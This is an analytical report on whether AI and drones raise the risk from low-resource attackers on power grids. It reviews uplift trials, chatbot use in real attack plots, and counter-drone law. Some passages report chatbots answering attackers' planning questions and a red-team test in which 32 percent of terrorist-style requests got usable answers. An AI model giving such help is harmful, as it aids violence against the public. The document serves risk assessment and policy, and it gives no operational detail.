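*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest practical trial, which did not find the big gains seen in written tasks. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on harmless versions of steps used to make a virus. The laboratory supplied everything they needed, but no one taught them how to use it.

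One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' misuse filters were switched off, so refusals by those filters can't explain a weak result. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

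Other results make a modest benefit seem more likely than none. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

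The models often made mistakes that a beginner couldn't recognise. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show correct technique.

This fits Kenney's distinction between knowledge a manual can convey and know-how that comes from practice. But the trial also suggests that experts can exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive was thought to depend heavily on it, yet more than half the internet group succeeded without a teacher.

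A smaller trial favoured AI more. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, luck would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in four. AISI has also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer, but this is evidence of uplift only if similar novices without AI fail more often.

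A co-author of the large trial warned that it might underestimate what AI can do outside a study, in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most from the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Four new models came out during the trial, and the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the co-author proposed running one about every six months to keep up with new models.

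### What experts expected

Before the laboratory results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts.

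| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest from the actual result. One trial with a small panel doesn't prove that experts usually overestimate uplift, but it is a reason to treat their estimates with care. Much of the published work on AI risk relies on such estimates, including Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks.

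Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to consider a much larger effect. If AI made novices five times as likely to complete the tasks, the median forecaster thought the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The risk would only roughly double because laboratory skill is just one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak. Skill is also just one of the obstacles to attacking the grid.

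### Hacking challenges

Hacking lies somewhere between written work and laboratory work because it takes practical skill but happens entirely on a computer, where AI can do more of the task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with lower-skilled people that AISI commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants tried to break into practice systems. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI.

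On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the larger gain for novices is only suggestive. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI encountered at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those who did needed three or more further messages.

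AI helped novices most with the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage. The laboratory trial had a similar pattern, in that more people in the AI group started the tasks.

A hacking contest produced the opposite result for beginners. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison by the training company Hack The Box of 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than RAND's trial because the teams were apparently not randomly assigned, so the teams using AI may have differed from the others in other ways. But it is a reason not to assume that AI always helps beginners most.

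RAND's result went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that agents available in April could solve every one of the same challenges in under an hour with little human help. When software can do the whole task, a trial of people asking a chatbot for advice no longer measures what a novice can achieve. Physical sabotage is different because a person or machine still has to carry out the plan.

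### What the trials imply for physical attacks on the grid

None of these trials tested a physical attack on infrastructure, and there may be no public trial of one. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of AI assistance but looked only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their list would not include a trial of sabotage.

The size of AI's effect depends on how hard the task is without AI, so the results from biology can't be applied directly to sabotage. When most people can already do a task, AI can't raise the success rate by much. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good test of uplift needs a task that very few people can complete without AI. Small-scale sabotage may not be such a task, since lone attackers in Arkansas, Quebec and Utah managed it before chatbots existed. Causing a long regional blackout is more like the hardest laboratory and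 hacking tasks, which most novices failed even with the AI of 2025.

The trials also left out many of the obstacles that stop real plots. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, paid the participants and put nobody at risk of prison. Their result is therefore some evidence about skill, but not about whether novices could obtain materials, keep a plot secret or hold their nerve.

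The early boost to beginners is the finding most likely to hold outside a trial. It would mainly raise N, the number of attempts, by keeping some would-be attackers from giving up. The effect could be smaller than in a trial, because volunteers have already agreed to turn up and try, or larger, because many people with a vague intention never take a first step.

Researchers could safely run a closer test by giving people with little money and no technical education a harmless practical task of similar difficulty, then comparing AI with the ordinary internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise starting from an explicit description of the attacker and choosing equipment that such a person could plausibly have. In an early version of their test, a ChatGPT model with audio and video often gave instructions to press a red button that did not exist. Such errors matter more to someone working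 alone than to someone in a well-equipped laboratory with staff nearby.

### Which risks AI developers track

AI developers concentrate their testing on a few kinds of catastrophe. The twelve companies covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had mostly built their safety policies around categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks outside those categories.

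Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of high-risk fields in which the general-release version has extra safeguards. The company grades models by how far they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to R&D World, it puts Fable 5.1 in CB-1, the lower of two categories, which is for models that might lower the barriers for a person with a basic technical background.

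Hacking a utility fits the cyber category, but sabotaging a substation in person doesn't fit any of the policies' risk categories unless a company treats it as part of some broader risk. This is probably partly a matter of scale, since the policies are meant to prevent catastrophes. Amazon's trial, for example, mostly used scenarios with at least 100 casualties. A blackout that leaves a city district without power for several days would usually fall short of that.

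Developers still try to block help with physical sabotage, and GAO's investigators ran into some of these safeguards. But a tracked risk category often requires a company to measure uplift before releasing a model, while a ban on misuse does not. Leaving sabotage out of the tracked categories is defensible if AI adds little to what small groups can already do, but the trials that developers have published so far do not test this.

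## How violent attackers have used AI so far

Criminal investigations show that some people who intend violence have turned to chatbots, which trials with volunteers cannot establish. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. No publicly reported case appears to involve a power grid or another utility, so the evidence comes from other kinds of violence.

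### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On New Year's Day 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just after the soldier inside shot himself. Within a week, police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. He had asked for technical information and buying advice, including how to stay anonymous. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer".

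ChatGPT seems to have answered at least some of his questions. OpenAI told Scripps News that the chatbot had given him information available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO later said much the same about the plans its investigators obtained.

The chatbot probably made little difference. The man belonged to the US Army's special forces, so he had far more relevant training than most low-resource attackers. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused only minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel. Sheriff McMahill thought the man had probably planned something worse. McMahill also said that everyone had expected AI to change their lives at some point, so his "game changer" remark sounds more like a comment on a new technology appearing in a police case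 than a finding that the attack depended on it.

In the second case, a 25-year-old man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The FBI said an AI chat program had helped with the planning, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. According to a federal complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), he asked an AI application technical questions that January. It is unclear whether the application refused to answer any of them.

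That complaint was against a second man, whom the Justice Department accused of sending the bomber large amounts of material. He had been buying it online since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he visited the bomber three days after the January chat. If the allegations are true, the bomber had a human partner who supplied physical material, which a chatbot could not do. AI may still have helped the bomber use it. Investigators included the chats in the complaint, but they don't appear to have said that the bomber would have failed without them.

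### Later cases

In several later cases, the attacker or suspect used AI for something other than technical help. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. It also reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to create images of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire. None of these uses would have made an attack easier to carry out.

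The November 2025 attack at the Red Fort in Delhi is more worrying. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for technical research beforehand. The attack was deadly, so nobody can dismiss the AI help on the grounds that little came of it. But a cell with ties to an international movement may also have had human teachers, and a watchdog's finding is weaker evidence than one tested in court.

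Two cases from August 2026 involve teenagers. Canadian police arrested one in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack for extremist reasons. They allege he used AI in the planning, but most details are still secret, according to ICCT. In Massachusetts, prosecutors said a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had used ChatGPT to look for theoretical ideas or fantasy stories about killing his family (CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026)). These chats might have strengthened an intention or only recorded one that already existed, and it's probably impossible to tell which from the chat log alone.

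On 3 December 2026, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors sent letters urging OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to do more to stop people from planning gun violence with their products. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that the letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas that had been linked to AI chats. The suicides are a serious reason for better safeguards, but they don't show whether chatbots make attackers more capable.

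Investigators rarely disclose how a chatbot responded, so the cases are a poor guide to how often safeguards work. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by sending more than 2,300 requests, based on what real terrorists had asked for, to 27 AI models. DW reports that 32 percent of the requests produced usable information. That figure is an average across the models, so the rate for the few that most people use could be quite different.

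### Chatbots and the grid attacks

No reports appear to address whether AI was used in the German grid attacks of September 2026. The published accounts of the suspect, including ABC News's, cover the attacks, the search and the letters claiming responsibility.

This silence is only weak evidence that he didn't use AI. Las Vegas police announced the ChatGPT use within a week, and the Palm Springs chats became public within three weeks. But both of those attackers were dead, so the authorities had no trial of the attacker to protect. The German suspect is alive and in custody, and federal prosecutors have good reason to withhold the contents of his devices for now. If there was a 50 percent chance beforehand that he had used a chatbot for planning, and a 20 percent chance that the public would know by now if he had, hearing nothing would lower the probability that he used one only to about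 44 percent.

The American record may stay just as thin, because guilty pleas avoid trials, where prosecutors would normally present what they found on someone's phone. *Power Grid Attacker Pleads Guilty, Faces Up to 20 Years* (McClallen, 2026) reported on 5 December that a man had pleaded guilty to attacking substations and stealing firearms. The two Pierce County attackers and Sarah Clendaniel also pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have little reason to publish chat logs if they can prove the damage without them.

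The people who sabotage European grids may use AI less than other extremists do. Violent left-wing and anarchist groups claimed the attacks around Cannes and the Berlin attack of January 2026. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) says that the use of AI "remained contested" among such extremists, some of whom oppose modern technology on principle. Europol thinks some of them probably use it anyway, for propaganda. Their objections may not last, since many people drop their objections to a technology once it becomes useful.

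### What agencies and researchers conclude

Europol, the EU's police agency, mainly describes terrorists using AI for propaganda. They have used it to make images, audio and video, and to run chatbots that recruit people and spread extremist ideas. Europol also briefly mentions that they have used AI applications for "preliminary research to prepare attacks", and says the same of right-wing extremists. It does not say how many such cases there were, or that any attack succeeded because of AI.

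Most terrorist attacks in the EU remain simple. Member states reported 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks for 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks. Europol expects simple attacks to continue and perhaps become more frequent. It also warns that new technology and the rapid spread of technical knowledge may lower the barriers to more complex attacks.

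These figures are a poor measure of grid sabotage because each country decides what to report as terrorism. Germany reported only jihadist attacks for 2025, and France only jihadist and right-wing ones. The total of 45 therefore seems to exclude the Berlin blackout of September 2025 and the outage around Cannes, although each cut off more people than most attacks on the American grid have. An increase in AI-assisted sabotage might not show up in Europe's main terrorism statistics.

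*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar picture, based on 41 official reports from national agencies in 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025. It concludes that the threat was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". AI does not appear in its key findings, which include lone attackers who mobilise quickly with whatever is to hand, and growing concern about critical infrastructure, mostly over hostile states. The underlying reports are now a year or more old, so they are better evidence about the first years of chatbots than about 2026.

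Defence24, a Polish defence news site, complained that Europol's report gave too little attention to AI and pointed to Cambridge University research based on interviews with members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to DW, the members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, maintain weapons and avoid detection. This is some of the best evidence that terrorists find chatbots useful in operations, because it comes from the users themselves. But Boko Haram has years of combat experience, and its members already have the weapons and practical skill that a lone attacker usually lacks. Their account also can't show how well they would have managed without AI.

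US authorities have mostly commented publicly on single cases, as the FBI did on Palm Springs. In March, Pfluger requested a GAO review of how AI has changed what extremists can do, which suggests that Congress did not think it had a satisfactory general assessment.

Researchers disagree more about how much terrorists' use of AI matters than about what they use it for. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, lists propaganda first among its examples of that use, including newsreaders that Islamic State supporters generated with AI. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, is more concerned about motive. He has warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. If he is right, AI would raise N even without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack.

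Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers now get from ChatGPT some of the support that they once got from planners in conflict zones. This matters because those planners were scarce and intelligence agencies could watch them. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists, though she thinks it can speed up someone's path to violence by validating their grievances.

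Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, is more worried. He accepts that a determined person will find most information eventually, but argues that AI lets people who lack time, resources or ability get much further. He also distinguishes between finding a manual and having a coach. This is the best argument against treating a chatbot as a faster search engine, though the laboratory trials give it only limited support. Hadley could still be right about newer models, which are better at teaching than those of 2025.

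### Why the recorded cases are a biased sample

The count of AI-assisted plots leaves out unsolved attacks, including most of the large grid attacks since 2022, because investigators have no chat logs to search without a suspect. It also leaves out anyone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help.

The recorded cases almost certainly understate how often attackers use chatbots. ICCT's eleven plots over 22 months come to about six a year. Even if all of them had taken place in the EU and met Europol's definition, they would make up only 13 percent of the attacks that member states reported for 2025. Many of the suspects in Europe are young, and far more than 13 percent of young people use chatbots. Would-be attackers may avoid chatbots to an unusual degree, but it seems much more likely that investigators often don't look for the chats or don't publish them.

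Publicity biases the record in the other direction by making AI look more important than it was. Europol describes two young men in Belgium whose ordinary internet searches led police to their plot in September 2025. Few people would emphasize the role of the search engine in that case. If the men had typed the same questions into a chatbot, the case would probably have made international news and entered ICCT's list, even if the chatbot's answers were no better than the search results.

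DW quotes the publication Militant Wire as finding a notable rise during 2025 in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. Some of that rise must also come from closer scrutiny, since police and journalists had more reason to look for chatbot use after the Las Vegas attack.

Even a real rise in use would not mean that AI caused any attacks. Suppose there are ten attacks a year, and the share of attackers who consult a chatbot grows from 20 to 80 percent because everyone is using chatbots more. AI-linked attacks would rise from two to eight a year with no added risk. In a Hudson Institute analysis of Islamic State's use of AI, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke cite political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Chatbots fit that description, so terrorists would probably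 have adopted them even if the benefit were small.

The EU figures for 2025 slightly resemble that example, because total attacks fell in the year that Militant Wire reported the rise in AI use. But annual totals this small vary a lot, and completed jihadist attacks rose from six to nine. Policing may have improved at the same time, which would hide a modest effect of AI.

More convincing evidence of uplift would be a series of cases in which untrained people succeeded where similar people had repeatedly failed before chatbots. For the grid, that might mean lone attackers with no technical background causing long regional blackouts. One such case could be due to luck, or the attacker could have had more training than investigators realised, but several cases with detailed chat logs would be hard to explain without AI.

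## What drones and autonomous flight add

A chatbot can give an attacker text and pictures, but someone still has to go to the site. A drone can go instead, which may matter more to a person who is willing to damage equipment but afraid of arrest. Hobbyists were flying cheap drones long before ChatGPT, so AI's contribution to the risk from drones is only what autonomy adds to an aircraft that a person could have flown by hand.

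### Three ways to fly a drone

In remote piloting, a person steers the aircraft by radio for the whole flight, usually while watching video from its camera. A modern camera drone hovers in place when the pilot lets go of the controls, so most beginners can fly one within an hour or two. Racing drones have much less automatic assistance, and learning to fly one takes weeks of practice and is a good example of acquiring tacit knowledge.

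In pre-programmed flight, the operator sets a route before take-off and the aircraft follows it using satellite positioning. Surveyors photograph fields and building sites this way. The operator needs hardly any flying skill but has to prepare carefully, because the aircraft can't react to anything missing from the plan. One chatbot in GAO's test drew a map with roads in the wrong places, and a drone following a route based on that map would repeat the error.

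With onboard machine vision, software interprets the camera's images during the flight and changes course in response, for example to steer around a tree or keep a moving object in view. This is the only one of the three methods that depends on AI in the usual sense, since following a list of coordinates takes only ordinary software. Hobby drones could already follow a cyclist by camera in 2016. Software that recognises a chosen object and completes the flight without a pilot is newer, and manufacturers have worked on it intensively during the war in Ukraine.

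| Kind of flight | What the person does | Where the person has to be | Aircraft per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steers throughout | Within radio range | Normally one |
| Pre-programmed | Plans the route in advance | At the launch | Several, with preparation |
| Machine vision | Chooses the task | At the launch | Several, with preparation |

Autonomy probably lowers the skill barrier least. Camera drones are already easy to fly, so autonomous flight software would help a beginner little. It would help more with aircraft that are hard to fly by hand, but only if it came ready to use, because setting it up without help is also difficult.

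Distance matters more because an attacker needs less nerve when far from the site. But an ordinary drone pilot already works from some distance away. Autonomy could increase that distance or let the attacker leave after launch, but this is a smaller change than switching from an attack in person to one by drone.

Autonomy could make the most difference by increasing the number of aircraft an attacker can fly at once, since a grid that absorbs one local loss may not absorb several together. Small crews already fly hundreds of drones in light shows along routes planned in advance, but they are professionals with expensive equipment and cleared airspace. A low-resource attacker would have to buy and prepare every extra aircraft, and AI does little to reduce that expense or work. The two burglars in Pierce County damaged four substations in one day without any aircraft.

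### The public cases

In July 2020 a drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania. It did not damage the grid or cause an outage. Federal agencies warned state and local officials about the incident the following year because the drone appeared intended to "specifically target energy infrastructure", according to the trade news site Utility Dive. The authorities have not publicly identified the operator, so the person's motive and training, if any, are unknown.

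Much more is known about the Nashville plot. Skyler Philippi, a man in his twenties from Columbia, Tennessee, told an FBI informant in July 2024 that he wanted to attack several substations. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee. Agents arrested him that November as he prepared to launch a drone at a substation. Newsday reports that undercover employees had travelled there with him, posed as his lookouts and supplied the material he believed would do the damage.

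Philippi first pleaded not guilty and complained to the judge that the undercover agents had violated his rights. In September 2025 he pleaded guilty to two federal charges, one for the attempted destruction of an energy facility and the other for trying to use a weapon of mass destruction, according to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*. He faced up to life in prison, and the court set sentencing for 8 January 2026.

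The FBI's part in the plot makes it hard to know what Philippi could have done alone. He might have given up, found another supplier or chosen a simpler method. But the case suggests that getting the material he needed was a bigger obstacle than flying. He tried to get it from people who were working for the FBI, and better flight software would not have helped him obtain it.

An FBI official said the attack could have cut power to thousands of homes. A successful attack might therefore have caused an outage no larger than the one in Pierce County, which affected about 15,000 customers. Philippi expected an attack on several substations to "shock the system", but nothing in the public record suggests he had the power-flow data needed to predict that.

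These two cases are far too few to estimate p, the share of attempts that succeed. If they were the only attempts ever made, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for p would run from zero to 84 percent. Other attempts may have gone unnoticed or unreported, especially if the drone never arrived.

Counts of drone sightings are no better as a measure of N, the number of attempts. Melissa Swisher of SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking services, told Utility Dive that when drones cause concern near critical sites, their pilots mostly seem to be watching or scouting the place, not attacking it. She is right that reconnaissance can help prepare an attack, but her company benefits when utilities worry about drones, and observers often can't tell from a sighting whether the pilot was scouting a site or filming the scenery.

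Non-state groups have caused blackouts with drones elsewhere, but the clearest cases involve groups that resemble armies. In January 2025 a drone attack on a hydroelectric plant in northern Sudan cut off power in parts of the country. The Sudanese army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary organisation with tens of thousands of fighters. Because the attack was part of a civil war, it is little evidence of what one person with a hobby drone could do.

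### Why the success of armies is a poor guide

In 2026 CSIS reported that strikes on Ukraine's energy system had tripled from earlier years of the war and had nearly collapsed the grid. Those strikes included missiles as well as drones. An army also has factories, trained crews and intelligence about what it has damaged. It can attack again before repair crews finish, and it can keep attacking even if it loses most of its aircraft.

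If defenders stop nine out of ten drones, an army that launches 500 still gets 50 through, while a person with one drone has a one-in-ten chance of success and may be arrested before trying again. An American substation is an easier target in one respect, because it has no air defences, unlike a city in wartime. But this helps only an attacker who has already solved the problems of materials, preparation and secrecy.

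State operations outside a war also need separate treatment. On the evening of 4 August 2026, an armed drone turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in eastern Germany, and specialists made it safe. *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Associated Press, 2026) describes one drone, while *Berlin blames Russia for attempted drone attack* (Chivers, 2026) mentions three. The incident disrupted flights, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*. On 1 September the German government blamed Russia. It said it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn and end the agreement under which a Russian cultural centre operates in Berlin.

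If Germany is right, the Leipzig attempt had state backing and still failed to destroy its apparent target. One failure doesn't show that such attacks are difficult, and the target was an airport, not a utility. Even if the attempt had succeeded, it would not be evidence about lone attackers, because a state can supply the money, equipment and training they lack.

The boundary between low-resource and state-backed attackers is less clear for sympathisers. CSIS judges that Iran has no long-range weapons able to damage energy infrastructure in the United States, but that pro-Iranian entities in the US are able to use drones as weapons. A sympathiser is a low-resource attacker unless Iran pays and equips them. Police may be unable to tell at first whether an attacker had that support, as in the German grid attacks of September 2026.

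War can also raise the threat quickly without any change in technology. In December 2025, Ball told Congress that E-ISAC knew of no specific, credible and imminent physical threat to the North American grid. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days the Department of Homeland Security reportedly urged American energy companies to increase their security. Any comparison of the threat in 2025 and 2026 therefore has to account for the war before attributing the difference to better drones.

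### What the GridEx VIII exercise concluded

NERC runs its GridEx exercise for utilities every two years. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by a discussion among executives on the 20th. More than 370 organisations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). NERC published the lessons on 2 March 2026.

The participants discussed a scenario in which several drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station. The attacks caused what Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* calls "extensive load shed", meaning that operators had to cut off many customers to protect the rest of the grid.

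The scenario included this outage because the organisers wanted to test how companies and governments would cope with a serious emergency. It also assumed a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The exercise therefore provides no estimate of how likely drones are to cause such an outage, and it is even weaker evidence of what a lone attacker could do with them.

The exercise is better evidence about the response. Participants found that several government agencies had issued different guidance on drones, and that it was unclear which laws apply to detecting them and which detection equipment is legal. The Department of Homeland Security had already published guidance on detection for critical infrastructure, but NERC thought companies needed more clarity. NERC also asked for clear guidance on restricting flights over critical infrastructure.

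NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the American and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify technology that companies can legally use. It also wanted governments to explain what help a utility could expect during an attack. NERC was asking for legal clarity more than better equipment. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that utilities use detection to learn the normal pattern of drone traffic near their sites, but can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

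### American law

The Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft and allows very few exceptions to the ban on interfering with one, so a utility that brought down a drone over its own substation could face penalties. For years, only the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had general authority to stop threatening drones. Even detecting drones was legally risky, because some of the best equipment decodes radio signals. Only a handful of federal agencies could lawfully use that equipment, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*.

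The SAFER SKIES Act changed this when President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. State, local, tribal and territorial police, along with prison authorities, can now qualify to detect, track, seize, disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat (Woods Rogers, *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*). They may protect critical infrastructure, among other places. The defence law also extended the federal government's own counter-drone powers through 2028 (Route Fifty, *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority*, 2026).

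Before using the new powers, officers must complete training from the Department of Homeland Security, and they can use only equipment the federal government has approved, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026). AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement* reports that Congress gave the government 180 days to publish detailed rules. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security published an interim final rule on 6 July 2026, about three weeks late, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

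The Act became law a month after GridEx VIII and partly addresses the complaints that NERC published in March. A utility can now ask a trained local police force for help as well as a federal agency. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, which sells counter-drone systems, expects this to make coordination more practical.

But the Act gives utilities no power to stop a drone. They depend on trained and equipped police arriving in time. This works best for events such as the 2026 football World Cup, which had 11 American stadiums and where the FAA could close the airspace around each match. Holland & Knight (2026) reported penalties of up to $100,000 for pilots who flew there without permission, along with possible confiscation and criminal charges. The United States has tens of thousands of substations, and for many of them the nearest officer is half an hour away, while a drone flight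 may last only a few minutes.

The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, wants the law to let companies limit flights near critical sites and intercept drones themselves. The argument for this is that only the company's own staff or equipment could act quickly enough. But jamming radio signals or knocking down an aircraft can endanger people nearby, and most of the drones a company would see belong to hobbyists, surveyors or other businesses. Utilities also fly drones to inspect their own lines. A narrow power for a few of the most important sites seems easier to justify than a general one.

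Restrictions on flying are a less drastic option. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a process for owners of critical sites to request them, but NERC was still asking for clear guidance ten years later. Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location. These rules help police distinguish innocent flights from suspicious ones, but someone prepared to commit a serious crime may not follow them.

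Utilities can take some steps without any new law. PNNL, a US national laboratory, advises them to put up signs banning drones, train staff to report unusual flights, and get to know local police and FAA officials. Spare equipment and fast repairs also help.

### European law

EU rules that took effect at the end of 2020 cover drone registration, pilot training and safe flying. They let each country close the airspace over sensitive places, but they don't specify who may bring a drone down. That depends on national law, which varies by country.

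Germany forbids flights over power plants and major grid installations without permission. The police of the 16 states do most of the enforcement, while the federal police concentrate on airports, railways and borders. In autumn 2025 the cabinet backed bills to let the federal police and the armed forces shoot down threatening drones. These powers are most useful at airports and military bases. A substation outside a small town still depends mainly on the state police, who face the same problem of distance as their American counterparts.

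Britain's main reform came in 2021, when Parliament gave police the power to order a person to land a drone. Officers must find the pilot before they can use that power, which is harder if the pilot has launched the drone and left.

The largest change for European utilities in 2026 comes from an EU directive on the resilience of critical services, which covers sabotage and natural disasters and has little to do with drones in particular. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the most important companies in energy and other sectors. Those companies must assess their risks and, within about ten months of notification, take measures to prevent disruption and recover from it. The directive gives them no authority to stop an aircraft, so their options remain mostly the same as in the United States: notice the drone, call the police and repair the damage.

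### Cheap drones or AI?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage by small groups causes 100 units of harm a year without drones, 110 with cheap drones flown by hand, and 113 once some of those drones can guide themselves. The drones add 10 units and AI adds 3. An analyst who attributed the whole 13-unit increase to AI would overstate its contribution more than fourfold.

The real numbers are unknown, but cheap drones seem to matter more than AI for now on each factor in the formula. Drones could raise N by letting people attack from a distance, and remote piloting already provides most of that distance. Autonomy might persuade a few more people who fear arrest to attack, though they would still have to get the materials and prepare the aircraft.

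Drones may even lower an attack's chance of success. The attackers who caused the large outages in Moore County, Berlin and the Cannes area worked from the ground. Using a drone adds technical steps, and if the plan requires material that is hard to get, searching for it creates more chances of detection. Philippi's plot failed this way. This is only one case, and a more capable person might do better, but it is a reason not to assume that drones make attacks more likely to succeed.

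The most plausible way for autonomy to add harm is by letting one person damage several sites at once. No public case shows a low-resource attacker doing this with drones. It would also require more money and preparation than most of the people in court records had, so it is unlikely but possible.

The best argument for expecting a larger effect from AI is that consumer technology improves quickly. If cheap drones came with software that could carry out a whole flight from a simple instruction, the operator would need less skill and less time near the site. Some defences would also become less useful, since jamming targets the radio link between aircraft and pilot, and British police can order a pilot to land only if they can find the pilot. But AI can also improve detection, for example by helping cameras or radar tell drones from birds. Big utilities can afford such systems, while the small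 local substations that attackers have damaged most often may go without them for years.

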